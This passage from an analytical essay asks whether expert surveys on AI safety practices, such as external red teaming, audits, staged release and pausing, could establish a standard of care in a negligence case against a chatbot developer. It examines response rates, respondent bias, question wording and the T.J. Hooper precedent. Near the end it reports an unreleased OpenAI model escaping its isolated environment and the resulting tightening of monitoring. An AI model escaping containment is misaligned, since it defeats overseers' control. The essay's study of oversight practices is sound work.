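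The 2023 team suggested that later surveys might include safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, and early-career researchers. Each addition would enlarge the field. The 50 people who endorsed external red teams would be half of a field of 100, 5% of a field of 1,000 and 0.5% of a field of 10,000. An expert witness who doesn't know roughly how large the field is can't tell the jury what share of it agrees.

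### The people who didn't answer

Between 54% and 99% of the 92 people invited to take the 2023 survey must favour external red teams, whatever the reasons 41 of them didn't answer. The lower figure assumes that all 41 would have rejected external red teams, and the upper figure (91 of 92) assumes that all 41 would have endorsed them.

The same calculation gives a much wider range for the 2024 study, in which 227 of the 303 people invited didn't answer. About 66 of the 76 respondents thought third-party audits would reduce CBRN risks, such as those from biological weapons. Depending on what the others think, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 22% to 97%.

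| Result | Agreed, of those who answered | Invited | If no one else agreed | If half the others agreed | If all the others agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023: companies should use external red teams | 50 of 51 | 92 | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023: companies should use staged release | 47 of 51 | 92 | 51% | 73% | 96% |
| Uuk and colleagues: audits would reduce CBRN risks | 66 of 76 | 303 | 22% | 59% | 97% |
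| Uuk and colleagues: staged release would reduce CBRN risks | 47 of 76 | 303 | 16% | 53% | 90% |
| Graber and colleagues: the doctor's care was below standard | 16 of 18 | 20 | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The Iowa malpractice survey, in the last row, had the fewest respondents but by far the narrowest range, because only two doctors didn't reply.

If fewer than half of the people invited to a survey respond, even a unanimous result can't prove that most of those invited agree. The 76 respondents in the 2024 study were 25% of those invited, and the 166 in the thresholds survey were 44%. In the 2023 survey, at least 47 people had to agree with a statement to make a majority of those invited. This was possible for the statements that every respondent had to answer, and exactly 47 agreed with staged release. It was impossible for the 20 optional statements, since none had more than 39 answers.

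The extremes are unlikely, because most people ignore a survey for ordinary reasons such as a full inbox. A judge might reasonably assume that the invitees who didn't reply resembled those who did, unless there was evidence that they differed. There is some such evidence for the 2024 study. Uuk and colleagues published the make-up of both the people they invited and those who replied, so readers can estimate each group's response rate.

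| Group | Approached | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Senior | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Junior | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |
| Living in the UK | 47 | 17 | 36% |

People in industry answered less than half as often as academics, senior people half as often as junior ones, and Americans about half as often as Britons. For a developer on trial in California, this means the people most like its senior engineers were among the least likely to reply. Statisticians often correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the groups that answered less often. Here, each of the six industry respondents would have to represent nearly nine invited people, so one changed answer would visibly move the result.

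### Where the respondents worked

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey were lab staff, but the researchers did not publish how many came from each company.

Thirty-three respondents let the researchers publish their names. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft. The 18 anonymous respondents may include staff from all three of those companies. The list suggests that Google DeepMind supplied at least 11 of the 25 lab staff, and possibly many more.

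A developer such as Meta could argue that the lab staff's answers mostly reflect the culture of one competitor, Google DeepMind. Respondents answered anonymously, but only one of the 51 failed to endorse external red teams, so at least ten of the 11 named Google DeepMind employees must have endorsed them. A plaintiff suing Google DeepMind over a model released without outside red teaming could argue that its own specialists had favoured the practice since spring 2023. The employees answered for themselves, not their employer, so their answers wouldn't bind the company, but they would be relevant to what it knew.

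Only 7.9% of respondents in the 2024 study came from industry, and Uuk and colleagues concede that they may therefore have missed practical views on feasibility.

The thresholds survey had more respondents from the private sector, but that includes far more than AI developers. Those who agreed to be named include people from PwC and IBM. The large developers on the list are Google, with one person, and Microsoft, with four. The four from Microsoft share a single entry, perhaps because they answered together, in which case their reply may be closer to a company position than to four expert opinions. Other named participants work for the International Energy Agency and for Colombia's national planning department. They may know a lot about regulation, but a court would hesitate to call them peers of a company that trains language models.

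### Authors who answer each other's surveys

Jonas Schuett led two of the surveys and Noemi Dreksler worked on two. Some respondents were also involved in more than one survey. Robert Trager answered the 2023 survey as a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran it, and later co-wrote the thresholds survey. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2023 survey and then took part in the one on thresholds. Holden Karnofsky answered both, first from the foundation Open Philanthropy and then from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

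The three surveys had 293 respondents in total, but at least one person answered two of them, so a witness who told the jury that 293 experts had responded would be overstating the number. Most respondents are anonymous, so nobody outside the research teams can say how many others answered more than one survey.

Some respondents had also worked with the people surveying them. The bibliography of the thresholds survey lists a 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. Ben Garfinkel, who helped run the 2023 survey, co-wrote that paper with at least four of the named respondents: Toby Shevlane, Mary Phuong, Jess Whittlestone and Allan Dafoe. When 98% of respondents agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, some of them were endorsing their own line of research.

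This is not improper. People who study a new subject tend to know each other, and it would be odd to leave out those who had thought hardest about it. But a jury that heard "51 experts" would probably assume they had reached their views separately.

### Which way would the bias run?

Lab staff have a reason to approve of what their employers already do. Some of the 50 statements came from the labs' own practices, and Schuett and colleagues note that red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Almost half of the respondents could therefore rate their own employers' practices. If the chatbot developer is a small company, it could complain that its largest competitors' staff helped define good practice as whatever their employers could already afford.

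Safety specialists could be biased for a different reason. Many people enter the field because AI worries them, and people who dismiss that worry seldom publish on it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, thinks it is practically zero. A list based on publications about AGI safety is much more likely to include people who share Yampolskiy's view than LeCun's.

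About 27% of the AI safety experts whom Uuk and colleagues approached answered their survey, compared with 24% of everyone else. This small difference gives little support to their suggestion that AI safety experts answered more readily, which could have over-represented the most worried people. Their choice of whom to approach mattered more, because more than a third of the people on their list were AI safety experts.

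A safety researcher at a large lab may be biased both by worry about AI and by their employer's interests, and the two biases don't necessarily cancel out. Both would lead the researcher to support external red teaming, because it appeals to a worried person and the employer already does it. They conflict on something like pausing development, which a worried person might want but an employer would not.

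### What the surveys' defenders can reply

Schuett and colleagues argue that their 92 invitees included a large number of the leading experts in a relatively small field. If the field is that small, the survey came close to a census, and the lack of a margin of error hardly matters. The main uncertainty would then be how the 41 people who didn't answer would have responded. But a small field also creates a problem for the injured user, because a larger share of it works for the defendant or its rivals. Judges have distrusted polygraph examiners partly because the examiners had a stake in the answer.

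The researchers also point out that their response rate was high for a survey of AI researchers. This strength is why the 2023 survey can show a majority among those invited and the other two can't.

#### Were lab staff speaking against their own interest?

The most interesting reply is based on the finding that lab staff agreed with the statements more strongly than academics or people in civil society did. People seldom say things that hurt them unless they believe them, which is why American courts sometimes admit an absent person's statement if it was very damaging to the person who made it. An employee who says that companies should pay outsiders to attack their models seems to be arguing for extra cost and delay at their own workplace.

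The answers probably didn't hurt the people who gave them, though. They were anonymous, so no respondent risked an awkward talk with a manager. The researchers had also looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, who often gain when a company does more of that work. For example, one of the 50 statements was that a significant fraction of lab employees should work on safety, which would give safety researchers more colleagues.

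Answers to individual statements give mixed evidence on whether lab staff put public safety ahead of their employers. If they did, they should have supported the practices companies would like least at least as strongly as other respondents did. They were less supportive of pausing training and notifying governments. But they were more supportive of two other practices that could cost a company money. Lab staff averaged 1.4 on giving independent researchers access to released models, compared with 1.0 for academics and 0.8 for civil society. On holding back any model far more capable than those already available, they averaged 0.9, compared with 0.4 for everyone else. None of these differences was statistically significant.

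In the thresholds survey, participants outside the private sector agreed fairly strongly (averaging 1.5) that the limits of current tests make it hard to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Private-sector participants averaged 0.7, so they seem to have had more faith in these tests, which companies largely run themselves.

The overall gap between lab staff and the rest is also less certain than the 2023 paper makes it look. Its statistical test pairs every value in one group with every value in the other and counts how often the first is higher. Twenty-five lab staff and 13 academics make only 325 pairs of people, but the paper reports a count of 325,295, which is possible only if the test paired individual ratings. One enthusiastic person's 50 ratings are not independent of each other, so the test overstates how certain the difference is.

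The comparison with civil society has a bigger problem. The paper reports 13 people in that group and a count of 1,106,715 pairs, but groups of 25 and 13 people who each rated all 50 statements could produce only 812,500. Either the count or the group size must be wrong. A lawyer whose argument relies on lab staff's greater enthusiasm would risk having this error exposed at trial.

So the reply works best when it is about a particular practice. A plaintiff could fairly point out that lab staff supported access for independent researchers at least as much as outsiders did. The same comparison would hurt the plaintiff's case on notifying governments, which lab staff supported less than outsiders did.

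### What reviewers made of the 2023 survey

The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to assess the 2023 paper. Both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025).

The user's lawyer would quote that verdict, and the developer's lawyer would cite the evaluators' criticisms. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" among the paper's key limitations. The second evaluator raised the concern about labs agreeing with statements drawn from their own practices. Pacchiardi and Reinstein also disclose that the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest, so the outside review was not entirely free of the problem critics see in the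 survey.

The evaluators were judging research meant to inform policy. A regulator can start from a list of widely supported ideas and consult more people before writing a rule, but a jury has to decide one case on the evidence presented and can't consult more experts.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues were more cautious in their paper than in *New Survey*, their blog post summarising the results. In the post, they wrote of "overwhelming support" and put "Broad Expert Consensus" in the title. An expert witness who had read only the post would be badly prepared for questions about the paper's limitations.

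### A thousand signatures

Open letters look like stronger evidence because they can attract far more names. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's IPO, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

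The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said more plainly that the Center had led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories six days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing Award winners and the technology accelerationist known as Beff Jezos.

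That is about twenty times as many people as answered the 2023 survey, but nobody knows how many people read the statement and decided not to sign. The website has no form for people who disagree. A thousand signatures would be a clear majority of a field of 1,500 but only 1% of a field of 100,000, and that assumes the signatories belong to the field. The signing form requires only a name and an email address. The signatories include respected AI researchers such as Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, but also the novelist Joanne Harris, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal.

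Some signatories also have a stake in lawsuits against AI companies. Meetali Jain runs Tech Justice Law, the group behind several suits against OpenAI. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which shares its name with one of the nonprofits suing Anthropic and four other companies.

Some of the statement's signatories also have ties to the surveys. Stephen Casper and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie had taken part in the thresholds survey before they signed. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark lead the Future of Life Institute, where three of the 2024 study's six authors worked. If a plaintiff cited that study against Anthropic, the company's lawyers would certainly mention this connection. But the signatures came two years after the study and don't show whether the researchers handled their data fairly.

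An open letter has an advantage over an anonymous survey because its signatories are named, and signing publicly takes more commitment than answering privately. But the statement doesn't mention red teaming, audits or any other specific precaution, so a jury couldn't use it to decide whether a month of in-house testing was careful enough. A lawyer would do better to call one of the AI researchers who signed it as a witness and ask what a safe company would have done.

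## Would the experts still agree if the questions were more specific?

Fewer experts would probably agree, though no published survey has tested this directly. The red-teaming statement that 50 of 51 specialists endorsed in 2023 reads in full: "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models." A company could follow it by paying two students to attack its chatbot for an afternoon, or by giving twenty specialists three months and the power to block the release.

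A court deciding whether the chatbot developer took reasonable care would need to know what the developer should have done instead. How many outsiders should it have hired, for how long and with what access to the model? Did any of them need to know about medicines? If they found a fault, did the developer have to fix it before release? The 50 people who agreed may have had very different answers in mind.

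### What the statements leave open

The other statements in the 2023 survey are just as general.

| Practice | Key words in the statement | What a court would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | "commission third-party model audits" | Who counts as independent, what they check, and whether a bad report stops the release |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | "extensive measures" | Which risks to assess, and how much work is enough |
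| Safety restrictions | "appropriate safety restrictions" | Which restrictions are appropriate |
| Staged release | "a small number of applications and fewer users" | How small, how long each stage lasts, and what evidence justifies the next one |
| Pausing development | "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | How dangerous, who decides, and when work can restart |

Some of the survey's statements are almost impossible to reject. None of the 51 respondents disagreed with the one calling for appropriate restrictions, which averaged 1.8 on the scale from −2 to 2, but the word "appropriate" rules out any restriction a respondent would object to. Support was weaker when Schuett and colleagues named particular ways of limiting a release. Staged release averaged 1.3, and so did the statement that companies should not open-source a powerful model unless they can show that this is safe. Releasing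 a model only through an interface that the company controls averaged 1.2, even though respondents only had to agree that companies should "strongly consider" it.

The same 51 people rated all four statements, so a difference between samples can't explain the drop. But the statements differ in the practices they describe as well as in their wording, and some respondents may just have disliked these three practices.

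Respondents disagreed most often with the statement that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist. This statement left little room for interpretation, and six of the 37 people who answered it disagreed.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, and call the result "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find broadly supported ideas that others could then work out in detail. Yet they also suggest that support for staged release was weaker because the statements about deployment were *too* general. Both explanations could be right, since respondents can fill in the details of a vague statement differently, with supporters imagining a sensible version and sceptics a foolish one.

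### No price and no deadline

None of the 50 statements includes the cost of a practice or what a company would have to give up to pay for it. Some experts who would readily recommend outside red teaming that costs $50,000 and delays a release by a week might hesitate if it cost $5 million and delayed the release by six months. A judge applying ordinary negligence would have to weigh that expense and delay against the risk.

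A larger survey suggests how much experts' answers can depend on whether they are asked to make a comparison. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked about the alignment problem, which they summarised as the danger that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. A majority (54%) called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

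The 2023 statements also have no deadline. Schuett and colleagues concede that some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now or within a year or two, and others in three to five years or as AGI approaches. If the developer released its chatbot in the summer of 2023, a respondent who meant "within five years" was not criticising the developer. The ambiguity matters less for a release in late 2026, because the one-to-two-year period is over and the three-to-five-year period has begun.

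### Assuming that the work is done well

Uuk and colleagues gave their respondents more detail, describing an audit, for example, as an outside assessment by people with access to tools for retraining the model or other suitable technical means. But they also asked respondents to imagine ideal conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator oversaw them.

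The parties in a negligence case may dispute whether the company did the work well. A respondent who assumes a good audit can't help a court decide whether a particular audit was good enough. Several participants objected that a measure's effectiveness depended on large "ifs", and the researchers accept that they may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. They also warn that agreement that a measure is effective is not necessarily support for adopting it, since they did not fully consider costs.

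The written comments suggest what those "ifs" were. Some experts feared that outside assessments of a company's testing would become "rubber stamps", and several doubted that evaluation firms had the skills for specialised subjects. At the conference where the team tried out an earlier list, one participant wrote that audits would be powerful only if someone defined acceptable risk and kept failing models off the market. Experts commenting on staged release pointed out that a malicious user could wait for the full launch, and that some dangers appear only when many people use a model.

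Participants also asked for concrete scenarios that matched a measure to a threat, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen. They thought this would have made their answers more precise.

### Statements that invite agreement

All 50 statements in the 2023 survey recommend a precaution, so a respondent who agreed with every one would look like a firm supporter of safety. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content *acquiescence*. Smith (2009), reporting on wording experiments in the General Social Survey of Americans, says the literature generally finds that people are inclined to accept a statement offered to them. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than five decades of research documenting the resulting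 bias. According to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, this bias can have important effects on estimates of how many people hold a belief.

The usual remedy is to replace the agreement scale with answers specific to each question. For example, researchers could ask how much outside red teaming a company should commission before release, with answers running from "none" to "more than three months". It's not clear that this helps, because *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) found little evidence in earlier work that such rewriting improves the data.

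Nobody can measure acquiescence bias in the 2023 survey, because it contained no pairs of opposing statements. The thresholds survey did contain such pairs. Participants leaned against a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral about two tiers of thresholds (0.02) and mildly favoured more than two (0.50). People who agreed with whatever they read would have given all three a positive score. Participants also firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone. If the 2023 respondents were similar, acquiescence may have raised the 98% figure a little, but it is unlikely to explain most of that agreement.

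A survey's choice of subject can also influence how people answer. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and that the survey "may have implicitly suggested that thresholds are desirable". Four participants complained that the fixed answers restricted anyone who rejected the survey's assumptions.

### How much wording can change AI researchers' answers

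Grace and colleagues gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups to find out how much their results depended on wording. If the groups are large and their answers differ, the difference probably comes from the wording.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| When machines will have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything | Every *task*: 2047 (1,714 people) | Every *occupation*: 2116 (774 people) |
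| Years until a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | Researchers named a probability and asked for the year: 17 years | Researchers named a year and asked for the probability: 34 years |
| Chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment | From future AI advances: median 5% (1,321 people) | From human inability to control future AI: median 10% (661 people) |
| How much society should prioritise AI safety research | Original definition | Definition with one more example, on bias: no significant difference (1,329 people in total) |

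The 69-year gap in the first row is surprising, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Besides the change from "tasks" to "occupations", two other differences may have contributed. People asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

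The median estimate was twice as high for extinction caused by losing control of AI as for extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is odd, because the first is included in the second and so can't be more likely. The narrower question may have drawn higher answers because it suggested a particular story. More detail can therefore raise an answer as well as lower it.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Those who had seen example odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who were asked in a different way.

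These are mostly forecasts, and people may hold steadier opinions about what companies should do than about what will happen in 2047. The last row of the table is the closest to a survey of safety practices, and there the wording made almost no difference. The effect size was −0.03, so the two groups' averages differed by 3% of the typical spread in the answers. But the two wordings differed only by one extra example in a list, which is a much smaller change than adding a price, a deadline and a description of the work.

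Anyone who quotes a survey figure in court should quote the question too. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced a panel of AI experts, thank the institute for changing how it reported a result after a critic pointed out that the question asked for a prediction about predictions.

### When the questions turned to how and how much

The thresholds survey comes closest to testing whether experts still agree when the questions are more specific, because it covered both general principles and ways of applying them. Average scores are again on the scale from −2 to 2.

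| General statement | Score | More specific statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 | Base risk thresholds on expert opinion, on other industries or on costs and benefits | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 | Have two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 | Use them to decide whether to deploy a model | 0.79 |
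| | | Use them to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| A company should look harder at a model that passes a risk threshold | 1.49 | Passing the threshold should not trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

Participants wanted thresholds to be justified, but none of the justifications offered for risk thresholds got more than mild support. They agreed more strongly (1.05) that threat models should inform capability thresholds. Participants chose "I don't know" most often (13.7%) on a detailed question, which asked whether there should be at least two tiers of thresholds based on computing power. If researchers asked the 2023 respondents whether outside red teaming should last at least four weeks, many might also answer "I don't know."

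Some of the drop has other explanations. The possible justifications for risk thresholds are alternatives, so a participant who strongly favoured weighing costs and benefits might have given expert opinion a lower rating. The average rating for each justification would then be modest even if every participant had a firm view. The statement about strict rules combines a reason with a conclusion, so someone who accepted the reason but still wanted the rule had no good answer.

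Participants strongly supported some specific statements, including those on checking models before release (1.46) and telling the board when a model crosses a red line (1.38).

The comparison suggests, but can't prove, that support for outside red teaming would weaken if the question were more detailed. Most people invited to the thresholds survey belonged to a policy network, whereas the 2023 team chose specialists in AGI safety and governance. Experts may also have more settled views on testing a model than on how many tiers of thresholds to have. A proper test would randomly assign the general statement to half of one group and a detailed version to the other half, as Grace and colleagues did with their questions.

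### Knowing that a remedy exists

The injured user could also use the 98% result to argue that the developer knew, or should have known, that a released model might do harm and that outsiders could look for faults first. A developer that released a chatbot in 2026 can hardly say that the idea was new, because specialists had recommended it almost unanimously three years earlier, and nearly half of them worked at AI labs. The vague wording matters much less for this argument, because a company that knows about the precaution can work out the details, such as whether testing should last a week or three months.

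Acquiescence matters less for this argument too. The statements came partly from companies' practices and published proposals, so the questionnaire and its references would be evidence that people knew of the remedy even if half the respondents had disagreed with it.

The developer's first reply is that knowing about a remedy is different from foreseeing a particular harm. The red-teaming statement mentions no harm, and the statement on dangerous capabilities gives misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as its examples. A man who asks for help with a novel and then takes the drugs himself is a very different case from an AI that seeks power. To show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of accident, the user would need other evidence, such as reports of similar cases or the developer's own test records.

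The other reply is that a company can know about a precaution and still reasonably not take it. Nearly every fire officer would recommend sprinklers, and every landlord has heard of them, but a landlord isn't negligent for leaving them out of a bicycle shed. The 2023 survey can help show that developers knew of a remedy, but not that it was as easy and cheap as the penicillin in *Hucks v Cole*.

### The red-teaming question a court would need

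For the chatbot case, researchers could replace the 2023 statement with a short description and a question about competence, much as the Iowa researchers did for doctors. The details below are invented.

> In March 2026, a company with 200 employees was preparing to release a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Six employees who had not built the model spent four weeks trying to make it give dangerous advice, including advice about medicines. They had full access to the model and could switch off its filters. They found 40 faults. The company fixed 36 and recorded why it considered the other four minor.
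>
> The company could have hired five outside testers for two weeks, which would have cost about $150,000 and delayed the release by three weeks. It decided not to, and released the chatbot.
>
> Judging by what developers knew in March 2026, which answer is closest to your view of the testing?
>
> (a) It was competent, and I would not have hired outside testers.
>
> (b) It was competent, but I would have hired outside testers.
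>
> (c) It was not competent, because the company did not use outside testers.
>
> (d) It was not competent, for another reason.
>
> (e) I don't know enough to judge.
>
> Please explain your answer.

People who chose (b) or (c) would probably all have agreed with the 2023 statement, but the two groups' answers would help opposite sides under a test based on what competent practitioners accept. A judge applying *Bolitho* could use the written reasons to check whether those opinions were logical.

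Respondents don't learn that anyone came to harm, so they can't reason backwards from the accident. They also know the price of the precaution and the date of the decision, and nobody has told them to assume that the testing went well.

The result would apply to little beyond this one case, though, and whoever writes the description can influence the answers. The developer's lawyer would want to include the 36 faults that the company fixed. The user's lawyer would want to add that none of the six testers had medical training or had tried asking for advice on behalf of a character in a novel.

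## Do developers do what the experts endorse?

Developers do some of what the experts recommend, but much of the public evidence comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities, has invited in outside assessors, and cancelled a release in September 2026 because the model did badly in safety tests. Companies have differed on pausing. Developers' practices matter in court because a defendant in an ordinary industry can cite what its competitors do, and the claimant may then have to argue that the competitors are careless too.

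### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American case on that argument is about two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 they left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. At about midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, in weather that looked fair. The next day they met a gale off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

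The barge and cargo owners sued, and in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) upheld a ruling that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because they had no working radio receivers. Their masters had brought their own radios, partly as toys, but the sets weren't working. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts at ten every morning and night. The morning forecast and a falling barometer had persuaded the master of another tow to shelter behind the breakwater, and three more tows had followed. The evening forecast was worse, and the two tugs could have heard it before they passed the breakwater.

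Only one line of coastal carriers supplied its tugs with radios, so by not supplying them the tugs' owner had done what most of its competitors did. Judge Hand held that this was no defence, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A good radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned the crew of dangers they could not learn about any other way. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but said that courts ultimately decide what prudence requires.

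Hand found no custom either way, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so he didn't need to condemn a whole trade. He said that the owners who supplied radios "were right, and the others too slack". This reasoning may suit AI better than his famous remark about a whole calling. With so few frontier developers, a claimant who can show that one or two of them took a precaution doesn't have to prove that the whole industry is behind.

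Hand also gave weight to the four masters who took shelter. He called their decisions "the opinion of impartial experts", formed in the same circumstances and confirmed by what they did. The specialists who endorsed external red teams in 2023 weren't deciding whether to delay a release, and they gave up nothing by agreeing. In the chatbot case, the closest equivalent to the four masters would be a company that had a similar chatbot ready at about the same time and paid outsiders to attack it before release.

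Two smaller points in the opinion also bear on surveys. The master of the *Hooper* testified that he would have turned back if he had heard the evening forecast, but Hand partly discounted this answer because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Hand also wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges sank in 1928. A court judging an AI developer would need to know the price of outside testing at the time of release, which may be very different from the price at trial.

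### Why a survey can't prove a custom

Suppose researchers had surveyed tug masters in 1928 and 98% had agreed that owners should supply radios. The barge owners could have used the result to show that people in the trade knew of the precaution and thought it worthwhile. But the court still wouldn't have known how many tugs carried a working radio unless someone had inspected the tugs or questioned their owners.

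The survey also doesn't show how many developers use external red teams, which 98% of respondents endorsed. If most do, the chatbot developer departed from custom, and the injured user can say so. If hardly any do, the user has to argue that the industry has lagged, and the survey becomes more useful to him because it suggests that informed people already thought the industry should do more.

The user would also need evidence that the precaution was affordable, that it worked, and that it would have prevented the loss. Those points decided the tug case. The master of the *Montrose* gave evidence that the precaution would have prevented the loss when he admitted that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard a forecast like the evening one.

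Expert opinion isn't always ahead of practice, either. Peters describes how cancer specialists were so sure of the benefits of radical mastectomy, a disfiguring breast operation, that they held up clinical trials for decades while thousands of women had a worthless procedure. If surveyed, those specialists would have strongly endorsed what they were already doing.

A lawyer also can't establish custom by counting how often published guidance recommends a practice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 recommended measures from 13 documents. Testing and auditing was the most common type, with 127, but the researchers warn that the number of mentions doesn't necessarily reflect how many companies have adopted a measure. The documents include the 2023 survey, the 2024 study of effectiveness and a draft of the European Union's code for AI developers.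 An expert witness who cited both the survey and this count as separate support would be counting some of the same recommendations twice.

### Four practices compared

The table shows the 2023 survey's results alongside examples of what companies have done. The average for pausing is on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Practice | Support in 2023 | Example of conduct | How well the example fits |
|---|---|---|---|
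| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | 98% agreed | OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had crossed the company's "Critical" line for hacking ability | Closely, but for one kind of danger |
| External red teaming or audit | 98% agreed with each | Four outside organisations began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026 | Partly, because it is a pilot at one company |
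| Staged release | 92% agreed | OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four steps in 2019 | Closely, but the example is old |
| Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear | Average 1.6 | OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026, while Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February | The two companies moved in opposite directions |

#### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the result of one such test programme. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had defined this level of ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model it placed there. The policy requires stronger safeguards for models at that level.

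A report like this is better evidence of custom than a safety policy. The twelve company policies that METR counted record what each company planned to do, and a company may not follow its policy. But OpenAI's report is about hacking, so it doesn't help a court decide how thoroughly developers test for bad advice about medicines.

At least one company now does more in one respect than many experts strongly recommended. In a 2023 survey, only ten of 36 respondents strongly agreed that companies should treat a model's internal use like an external release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. It tightened these safeguards after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated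 computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A lawyer who relied on the 2023 survey to describe what careful companies do internally would have used an outdated figure.

#### Outside testers

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the publication of results, which may address some of the concerns about independence that experts raised in the 2024 study.

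The programme wouldn't help the injured user much if the chatbot came out in March 2026, eight months before it did. It is also a pilot, and its subject is broader than whether a chatbot will give out dangerous doses to someone who claims to be a novelist. OpenAI may well have used other outside testers before then. Schuett and colleagues noted that red teaming was already common at the largest labs in 2023, though they did not say how much of it was done by outsiders.

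Counting the companies that use external red teams would first require defining the term. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the paper version of the MIT project, that red teaming can mean many methods aimed at many threats, with little consensus on who should do it. Two companies could both truthfully report external red teaming after doing very different amounts of it.

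Companies also have good reason to publicise the precautions they take and keep quiet about the ones they skip, so the public record probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. A claimant's lawyer can ask the court to order disclosure of test plans, budgets and emails, which would be better evidence of custom than blog posts.

#### Staged release

Staged release is easier to check from outside than red teaming. Companies announce who can use a new model and when access widens, so a lawyer could use the announcements to count staged releases. The difficulty is deciding which releases qualify. A company might offer a model to paying customers a week before everyone else to avoid overloading its computers, and the release would look staged even though the delay wasn't for safety.

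GPT-2 is a clearer case. OpenAI published progressively larger versions of the model between February and November 2019 because it was worried about misuse. This shows that releasing a model in stages was practical well before 2023, but what one company did with a much weaker model is weak evidence of the custom in 2026.

### Pausing and not pausing

The 2023 statement was that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI came close to doing this in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites as background the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. On the same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety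 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment.

A court would want to know which activities a company had stopped, because "slowing", "pacing" and "pausing" mean different things, and a company can halt its largest training run while continuing everything else. Nobody asked the 2023 respondents whether a partial or temporary halt would satisfy them.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

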